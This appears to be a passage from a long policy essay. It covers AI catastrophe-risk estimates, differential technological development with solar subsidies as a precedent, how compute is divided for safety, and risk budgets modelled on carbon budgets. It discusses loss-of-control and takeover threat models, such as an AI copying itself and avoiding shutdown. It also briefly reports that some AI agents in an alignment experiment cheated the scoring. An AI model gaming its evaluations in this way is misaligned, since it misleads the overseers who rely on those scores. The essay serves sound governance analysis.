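4. They choose measures, carry them out and monitor the results.

Communication continues throughout, and how widely people participate depends on the problem. Specialists can handle a question that is merely complicated, but a dispute over values should involve the wider public.

India held its public meetings after the regulator had finished its evaluation and made a recommendation. By then people could do little except support or oppose the recommendation. If the government had consulted them at the start, they could have asked for independent long-term feeding studies, or for varieties from public institutes to come first, as Ramesh later suggested.

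### How people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

Surveys, forecasting tournaments and chains of probabilities are the main sources of these estimates.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on future AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents was asked about the chance of the same result through human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second estimate should have been no higher than the first, but the change in wording doubled it.

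In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. Participants made individual forecasts, then discussed their reasons in teams and could revise their numbers. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

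In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
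| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5 per cent. The chain lets readers see where they disagree, but moderate changes to the estimates have a large effect on the total. Raising both 40 per cent estimates to 60, for example, brings it to about 12 per cent. Critics add that people tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities, so dividing a story into more steps can make it look less likely. The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who worked through a similar set of steps gave totals from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, so the highest was almost four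 million times the lowest.

The estimates cover different events and periods, so they are not directly comparable. They also predate the incidents of 2026. Geoffrey Irving's more recent figure of about 50 per cent is much higher, but it is one person's rough estimate.

### A debate that did not close the gap

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful discussion would make such estimates converge. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, consulted experts and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

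At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

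The sceptics and the worried group agreed more about the long run. When asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30 per cent and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast AI would change the world and how well people would adapt. More discussion was unlikely to resolve it, because the two groups began with different views of how the world usually changes.

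A government that wanted one number would have to combine the two estimates. The ordinary average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for very unequal estimates, is about 1.5 per cent. Few voters would notice which method was used, but the choice could change recommendations based on any model that takes the risk as an input, such as Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

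### Cremer and Kemp on whose values count

The numbers also depend on what people count as a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that research on existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism. The paper cites a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In another survey, 90 per cent of respondents from a transhumanist association were men.

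These values affect what researchers recommend. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this comparison strange. They also criticize the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk of the coming century and partly bases his estimate on a survey of AI researchers. He recommended research on making advanced AI safe, but they wish he had considered stopping or delaying its development.

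They also object to who funds the research. In *Democratising Risk*, an earlier version of the same work, Cremer and Kemp (2021) list the field's wealthy donors. By their count, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of human extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. Scientists would then not need to agree on the value of space settlement to estimate how a pandemic or an AI system might kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp also want a broader public to help decide which risks are worth taking, and they name citizen surveys, moratoria and transparency as options the field has neglected.

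Cremer and Kemp make a convincing case for separating extinction from other losses, because people with very different values oppose extinction. Some of their other complaints fit the field less well in 2026, because several prominent people who worry about AI, including Irving, now favour a pause. They also acknowledge that an unpopular view can be correct. Longtermists would add that future people, who have the most to lose from extinction, can't take part in any survey or assembly.

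### What a public deliberation on AI can settle

Deliberative polling is one way to hear from a broader public than whoever turns up. Organizers recruit a sample of people that resembles the population and survey their opinions. Participants then receive balanced information, talk in small groups and question experts before the organizers survey them again.

In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method to study the views of about 500 people in the United States and India on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants were generally comfortable with agents doing routine, low-risk work but more cautious about medical and financial decisions, where they wanted people to keep more control.

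The forum is better evidence of considered public opinion than the Indian meetings, because it didn't depend on who chose to attend. But technology companies, including Meta, helped organize it, and it dealt with how agents should behave rather than whether anyone should build more powerful AI. Participants could say which decisions they wanted to keep for themselves, but they had no special knowledge of how likely an agent was to escape its developer's control, and two more days of discussion wouldn't have given them any.

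### The case for putting numbers on risk

People who favour numerical estimates reply that officials judge probabilities whether or not they write them down. Suppose that delaying an AI model would lose 1 unit of benefit and prevent a catastrophe that would destroy 10,000 units. An official who weighs these losses and refuses the delay is acting as though the chance of catastrophe is less than one in 10,000. If she says only that the risk is "remote", nobody can tell whether she has considered that threshold.

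Words can also hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that wording, what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Forecasters can at least check short-term forecasts against outcomes. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe. This doesn't prove those estimates were too low, because mathematical ability alone doesn't make an AI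 dangerous.

The other reply is that the public can get technical facts wrong. Ramesh gave weight to warnings from critics such as the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, who wrote that the health risk was too high for release. In 2013 a journal retracted his later study of modified maize in rats because its results were inconclusive. Ahmed and colleagues describe a strong scientific consensus that modified crops are safe to eat. Neither people at a public meeting nor a minister who reads hundreds of letters can reliably tell a sound warning about toxicity from a weak one.

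But expert risk estimates would not have resolved the objection to Monsanto, and the missing tests were still needed despite the experts' work. Ramesh could have asked independent scientists to estimate the chances of toxicity, gene flow and pest resistance, and asked the public which of those risks were worth taking and who should own the seed. A government could do the same for frontier AI, but it would have to give citizens both the 20 per cent and the 0.12 per cent estimates, with the reasons for each, because giving them only an average would make part of the decision for them.

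## Solar power subsidies and differential technological development

Ramesh had to decide whether to allow a technology or hold it back. Governments can also influence which technologies arrive first by subsidizing the safer ones, as several did with solar power. Their subsidies helped take solar from a very expensive source of electricity to one of the cheapest, and some researchers now see this as a precedent for managing the risks of AI.

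### How solar panels became cheap

*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) draws on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. An American company made the first commercially usable solar cell in 1954. The US government paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s, and Japan began a large rooftop subsidy in 1994. In 2000 Germany greatly increased its feed-in tariff, which gave producers of renewable electricity long-term contracts above the retail price (MacroPolo, 2021). The market for panels quadrupled, and German households and businesses paid for the subsidy through their electricity bills.

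German demand made it worthwhile to build much larger factories. Chinese entrepreneurs, nearly all trained in Australia, built them in the 2000s and sold many of the panels to Germany. In a lecture, Nemet (2019) dates the Chinese state's main support to 2009 and 2010, when it provided tens of billions of dollars in cheap loans. China introduced its own feed-in tariff in 2011 and was the world's largest market for panels by 2013.

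The table gives selected years from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023).

| Year | Price per watt, in 2021 dollars | Cumulative capacity, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 115.28 | 0.5 |
| 1990 | 10.53 | 212 |
| 2000 | 5.66 | 1,103 |
| 2008 | 4.15 | 14,725 |
| 2012 | 0.95 | 101,645 |
| 2022 | 0.26 | 1,046,614 |

The learning rate is the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative output doubles. Our World in Data (2024) puts it at around 20 per cent for solar power. If r is the learning rate and n the number of doublings, then

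price = first price × (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

Ten doublings increase production about a thousandfold. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, they reduce the price to 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, of its starting level. Solar capacity grew almost a thousandfold between 2000 and 2022, so a panel that cost $5.66 per watt in 2000 should have cost about 62 cents in 2022. It actually cost 26 cents, which implies a learning rate of about 27 per cent over those years.

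The price of solar panels also fell unevenly. Between 2000 and 2008, capacity grew thirteenfold but the price fell by only 27 per cent, partly because purified silicon was scarce. The price then fell by 77 per cent in four years as silicon became cheaper and Chinese factories oversupplied the market. A government that had judged the German subsidy by its first eight years might have called it a failure.

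The curve alone doesn't show how much of the fall in price the subsidies caused, because lower prices also increase sales. Nemet's history is better evidence of cause, since it connects particular factories to the policies that created demand for their panels. It also shows that solar power took about six decades to become cheap after the first commercial cell.

Cheap panels had drawbacks too. ITIF, an American think tank, suggests in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) that they may end up costing more than expected. Several Western manufacturers went bankrupt when prices collapsed, and the survivors had less reason to risk money on new designs. Nemet says in Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* that about 85 per cent of solar production is now in China.

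*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new solar plants at $44 per megawatt hour. More than 90 per cent of large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. But solar power reduces climate risk only when it replaces fossil fuels, and global carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in 2024.

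### Bostrom's proposal and its later versions

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* proposed the general strategy of differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Bostrom thought a complete ban on a profitable technology was probably impossible. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do limited damage, but a single violation could be fatal if it involves a machine that copies itself in the wild. Even if people will eventually build a dangerous technology, they can still try to develop defences against it first.

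Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the idea of differential technological development using low-emission energy as a precedent. Their first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), presents it as a principle of responsible innovation that may help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. The revised version describes it more modestly, as one way to find options that governments should then examine more broadly. They had renamed the idea by the time they published the journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

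*Differential Technology Development*, which Sandberg co-authored, distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Most of the examples outside AI in this table come from that paper.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example outside AI | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at a coal power plant | Training a model to stop and ask when it cannot do a task within its permissions |
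| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against a whole class of viruses | Software that finds and repairs security flaws before AI agents can exploit them |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | A specialized drug-discovery model in place of a general agent |

The solar precedent is weakened by the fact that solar power is a substitute for the harmful technology, whereas most of the AI debate is about safety technologies. Solar panels compete with coal for the same customers, so making them cheaper takes business from coal. Better alignment research doesn't take customers from frontier models, and may attract more by making the models more reliable.

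Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a defensive variant in 2023 called d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that make attack harder, such as secure software, clean indoor air and tools for checking information. He prefers decentralized defences because he fears that a central authority with the power to stop dangerous technologies would itself become dangerous. His version therefore appeals to people who distrust the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example. It would help much more against people who misuse AI than against an AI that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

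### Foresight and control over timing

The strategy requires people to predict which technologies will reduce risk and to influence when those technologies arrive. Predictions about technology are often wrong. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

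Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Similarly, a large quantum computer could break most current encryption, so cryptographers are already introducing methods meant to withstand such attacks.

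It is easier to control when technologies arrive by speeding some up than by slowing others down, because one willing funder may be enough to start a safety project, while a ban can fail if one developer ignores it. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can enforce the rule. Frontier AI currently needs large data centres, but demand for it is very high and its developers work in several countries.

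Funding speeds up some research more than other research. Sandberg adopts three conditions for a successful technical fix: it acts directly on the problem, people can measure its success without much dispute, and it improves a technology that already works. Solar panels met all three by 2000, and anyone could compare their price per watt with the previous year's. Alignment research has no equivalent measure, so a subsidy for "aligned AI" might pay developers to improve whatever score the government chose.

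Safety technologies can also come too late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code, but resentful officers delayed the work, and some codes were allegedly all zeros. Sandberg concludes that engineers should build security in from the start.

### The duty to substitute in chemicals law

Differential technological development doesn't oblige anyone to use the safer technology once it exists, but chemicals law sometimes does. An EU directive requires employers to replace a substance that causes cancer with a safer one where this is technically possible. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a company that wants to keep using one of the most hazardous substances on the market must apply for authorization and analyse the alternatives. If the company cannot adequately control the risk, the European Commission may grant authorization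 only when the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Sweden tested this rule in court after the Commission authorized two lead-based pigments for paint in 2016. The EU's General Court annulled the authorization in 2019 because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were unavailable, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2021. Doubt about the alternatives therefore counted against the company that wanted to keep selling the pigments.

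An AI version might require a hospital to use a specialized model for reading scans unless it could show that only a general agent would do the job. The rule would be narrower than a ban and would create a market for safer models, much as the feed-in tariff created one for solar panels. The rule's weakness is that regulators have to know which product is safer. Many manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that can interfere with hormones, with the closely related bisphenol S, which later studies suggested could have similar effects. A developer could replace one large agent with several small ones that were just as hard to control together.

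The duty also has no effect where no substitute exists. No safer product offers everything people expect from superintelligence, so a substitution rule could cover many uses of AI without covering the most dangerous project, building superintelligence.

### How much effort goes to safety

There is little public data on how AI companies divide their effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic figures that put safety at about 6 per cent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible the next year. Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages are shares of different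 totals, and a company can raise its figure by relabelling other work as safety.

AI systems might do much of the research themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had studied how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for how people might supervise an AI more capable than they are. Human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97 per cent after five more days. But their most effective method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some agents found ways to cheat the scoring.

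The experiment suggests that AI can speed up alignment research on tasks whose results a computer can score. Capability research has many more of these tasks, so automation might speed it up at least as much and leave safety no further ahead relative to capabilities.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a regulator should divide a company's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed they get 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later risk by e<sup>−S</sup>. If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, the speed of learning relative to full speed is

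½ + ½√(s ÷ 5)

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the company's learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns.

The extra computing power can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. In Gan's baseline, customers are the better source if they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of the computing power once the research is complete. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. According to the company accounts Gan uses, at least 73 per cent of spending on computing goes to things other than serving paying customers. If capability research takes that much, it is the better source in any case, because losing one percentage point delays it less when its share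 is larger.

Gan also finds that the company should spend more on safety early, since knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of their service over the 18 months, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower.

These percentages follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a judgement taken from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If alignment research is less productive than this, the benefit would be smaller. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period. The speed of safety progress is also a variable in Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

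### Objections and replies

Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew far more money into capability research.

Supporters can reply that the gap between safety and capability matters more than whether a project affects both. If a project brings a needed safety method forward by 12 months and dangerous capabilities by four, safety gains eight months, but the project makes things worse if those numbers are reversed. This is a sensible test, but nobody can measure those months reliably, and a company has a commercial reason to overestimate how much its work speeds up safety. Research that mainly reveals danger, such as testing whether a model hides its abilities, is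 probably safer than research that makes models more useful.

A related objection is David Collingridge's dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, too many people depend on it. Sandberg answers that people often disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good overall. Opponents and supporters of AI can both want better cybersecurity, which would be useful even if their forecasts were wrong. This answer is less convincing for slowing risky technologies, the other half of the strategy, because a mistake there could delay something people need.

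A dangerous technology may also be needed to develop the defenses against it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that it was desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help manage other dangers, including nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Sandberg describes a similar argument for a "cautious but speedy approach": if humanity faces serious risks every year without superintelligence, a long delay prolongs its exposure to them. He notes that AI safety researchers still dispute this argument. Even if it is right, it supports developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but doesn't justify developing it before anyone knows how to control it.

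Christiano relies on the same idea when he expects earlier AI systems to help with alignment research. Solar power is a partial parallel, because Chinese factories made many of the world's panels with electricity from coal, and the panels then produced far more energy than was used to make them. But a panel made with coal power works as well as any other, and engineers can measure its output. A misaligned AI could produce safety research with a flaw that its developers don't notice until they have relied on it.

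## Carbon budgets and risk budgets for AI

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen temperature. Some philosophers and AI researchers want a similar budget for the risk of catastrophe, which would cap the total risk and divide it among the activities that add to it.

### How much carbon dioxide is left

Carbon dioxide affects the climate for so long that warming depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted, and much less on the timing. A temperature limit therefore implies a finite carbon budget. If one country uses more of the budget, others must use less or warming will exceed the limit.

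According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. They will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes this year, and at that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. In September, the United Nations declared that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026). A year ago, the Global Carbon Project put the much larger budget for 2°C at 1,055 billion tonnes, or about 25 years of emissions.

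The size of a carbon budget depends on how sure people want to be of staying within the temperature limit, so adopting a budget means accepting a level of risk. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50 per cent chance of staying under 1.5°C, but only 30 billion for an 83 per cent chance. Estimates already included probabilities in 2009, when Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2050 would bring a 25 per cent chance of passing 2°C, according to Common Dreams' *How Much Should We Leave in the Ground?* (2009).

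The 2015 Paris Agreement set temperature limits but not each country's share of the remaining emissions. If governments divided the 150 billion tonnes in proportion to current fossil emissions, China, which produces 32 per cent of them, would get 48 billion tonnes, and India, with about 8 per cent, would get 12 billion. If every person had an equal share, China and India would each get about 26 billion tonnes, because their populations are similar. Some people would also count past emissions, which leaves countries that industrialized early with little or nothing. Ian Campbell, writing for SGR (2025), a British group of scientists who campaign on ethical questions, argued that the UK would use up its fair budget in 2027.

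### Dividing up a risk of catastrophe

A risk budget caps the total probability of catastrophe over some period. Toby Ord proposes one in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage quoted in *what is existential security*, he calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and describes it as a non-renewable resource that each generation must share with later ones.

If n activities each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the total probability is

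1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Fifty model releases that each carry a 0.1 per cent risk have a combined risk of about 4.9 per cent. Under a cap of 1 per cent, divided equally, each release could carry a risk of about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. A regulator could also divide the cap unequally. If 49 releases carried a risk of 0.01 per cent each, the fiftieth could carry about 0.5 per cent, and the regulator might reserve that share for a model with unusually large benefits.

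A risk budget covers a whole series of releases, which helps when each one looks harmless alone. With a budget of 1 per cent, a regulator could approve ten models at 0.1 per cent each but not an eleventh. The eleventh is no more dangerous than the tenth, so the cut-off is arbitrary, but legislators can choose it before they know which company it will affect.

The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the percentage. The forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could require each company to incur less than 1 per cent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers this kind of rule ideal but admits that it may be hard to carry out competently. If three companies each used their full allowance for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 per cent. A monthly cap only limits how fast risk builds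 up, so a true budget would also have to cap the total.

### Why a low risk has to last

Even a small risk per century adds up if it never falls. Suppose humanity faces a constant risk r of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving at least i more centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>, and adding up these chances for every i gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) ÷ r

Humanity could expect to survive 4 more centuries if the risk per century stays at 20 per cent, and 999 if it stays at 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, Ord notes, humanity could expect about 100 more centuries, only 5 per cent of the time it has already survived.

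Ord therefore wants the risk to keep falling. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the risks of all future centuries would add up to 10 per cent, so humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because some work done now, such as building institutions to manage risk, would protect many later centuries.

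The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses the constant-risk model to challenge longtermists who believe that the risk is high. He supposes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. If humanity does survive the century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is v ÷ r. The value of the cut is therefore

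f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because the risk level cancels out of the calculation. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century. A reduction of a fixed amount is worth less when risk is high. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years if r is 0.2 per cent, but six months if r is 20 per cent, because at the higher risk people who survive this century will probably not survive many more.

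A century of human life is still worth a great deal. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, for example, assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. Under a constant risk, humanity could expect to last that long only if the risk were about one in ten million per century. Thorstad also considers a case in which the value of each century grows quadratically, so that the second century is worth four times the present one, the third nine times, and so on. At a constant risk of 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then still worth less than five times the present century, according to the later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*.

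The main reply is that risk may be high now but fall once people learn to manage dangerous technologies, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table uses his formula to value the same one-tenth cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period. The values are in centuries of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 0.1 per cent per century | Later risk of one in a million per century |
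|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 | 2,700 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 | 290 |
| Permanent | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably false, and longtermists who accept it have to explain what would make the later risk so low and keep it there. For AI, preventing a disaster this decade would have astronomical value only if people also made later decades safe.

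### How small the cap should be

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an American aviation standard under which the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

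The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. By his own rule, AI should have a much stricter limit, since a plane crash kills hundreds of people at most. Price doesn't specify what corresponds to a flight for AI, which could be a model release, a month of operation or a whole development programme.

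Price's rule is about when to take a danger seriously, not when to stop the activity. It puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. But a low threshold helps little if the people estimating the risk are too optimistic. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

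The rule can also require attention to almost anything. If a danger to seven astronauts deserves attention at a probability of one in 100,000, and the threshold falls in proportion to the number of people at risk, a danger to eight billion people deserves attention at about one in a hundred trillion. Munthe compares this problem to a black hole. To avoid it, the rule needs a further requirement, such as a plausible mechanism for the harm.

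### Capability thresholds and the EU code

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each specify levels of ability at which they must strengthen security and restrict use, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. One such level might be the ability to give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a probability, but capability levels can't be summed into a total risk, so a hundred models that each fall just short of a threshold trigger no extra safeguards, however large their combined risk.

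Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The problem persisted into 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

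Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code asks them to sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to decide which tiers are acceptable. They must allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each developer chooses its own tiers, and the code sets no limit on their combined risk.

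Several developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors already offer. If each new model adds only a little risk, all of them pass while the total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this build-up across the industry as an unsolved problem.

Two recent proposals come closer to a budget. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a maximum risk among the data, hardware and models of one AI system and keeps updating estimates of how much each has used, but it doesn't divide a total among companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from bank regulation, which weights a bank's assets by their riskiness, and scores an AI system by multiplying its training computation by measures of its autonomy and reach. Regulators could use such scores to divide a budget among companies, but they would still have to decide what probability of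 catastrophe each point represents.

### A monthly ceiling and a deadline

Keeping risk under a cap may take longer than a government is willing to wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard rate of irreversibly losing control over AI and a deadline for development. The deadline allows each level of capability to be delayed by at most a year, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

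Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Gan separates the hazard of running a model, which grows with time, from the hazard of training a more capable one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing that advance increases the hazard from running models and leaves the hazard from training unchanged, so it lowers the total only if people use the time to make later models safer.

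Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three companies share a hazard ceiling of about 0.049 a month. Without any safety research, running the final model would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety, it would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard and about 17 months to get under the ceiling. The deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

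Under one plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level; at 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

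Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats its 75 per cent risk figure as a judgement rather than an estimate. Gan cites another forecasting group's figure of 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are lower still. The choice of figure can determine whether a fixed ceiling has any effect. At 75 per cent, companies developing at full speed exceed the ceiling after about 13 months. If the risk were 5 per cent and rose in the same pattern, the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month, and the companies would never have to slow down.

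### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Governments can check a carbon budget against measurements. The latest global report raised its figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, or less than 1 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use are harder to estimate, but no uncertainty in the carbon accounts is as large as the disagreement over AI, where one informed group's median estimate was more than 160 times another's. One assessor could therefore report that developers had used almost none of their risk budget while another reported that they had used it up years ago.

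Tonnes of carbon dioxide can also simply be added together, whereas the total risk from several models depends on how their risks are related. The total of 4.9 per cent for fifty releases assumes that the risks are independent. If either all fifty models or none of them had a hidden flaw that always caused a catastrophe, the total could be as low as 0.1 per cent. Shared mistakes in testing can instead raise the total above what assessors estimate. Suppose assessors rate each of fifty models at 0.02 per cent, but there is a 2 per cent chance that their tests miss something that makes the real risk 5 per cent per model. The total is then about 2.8 per cent, almost three times the 1 per cent cap that the ratings appear to meet.

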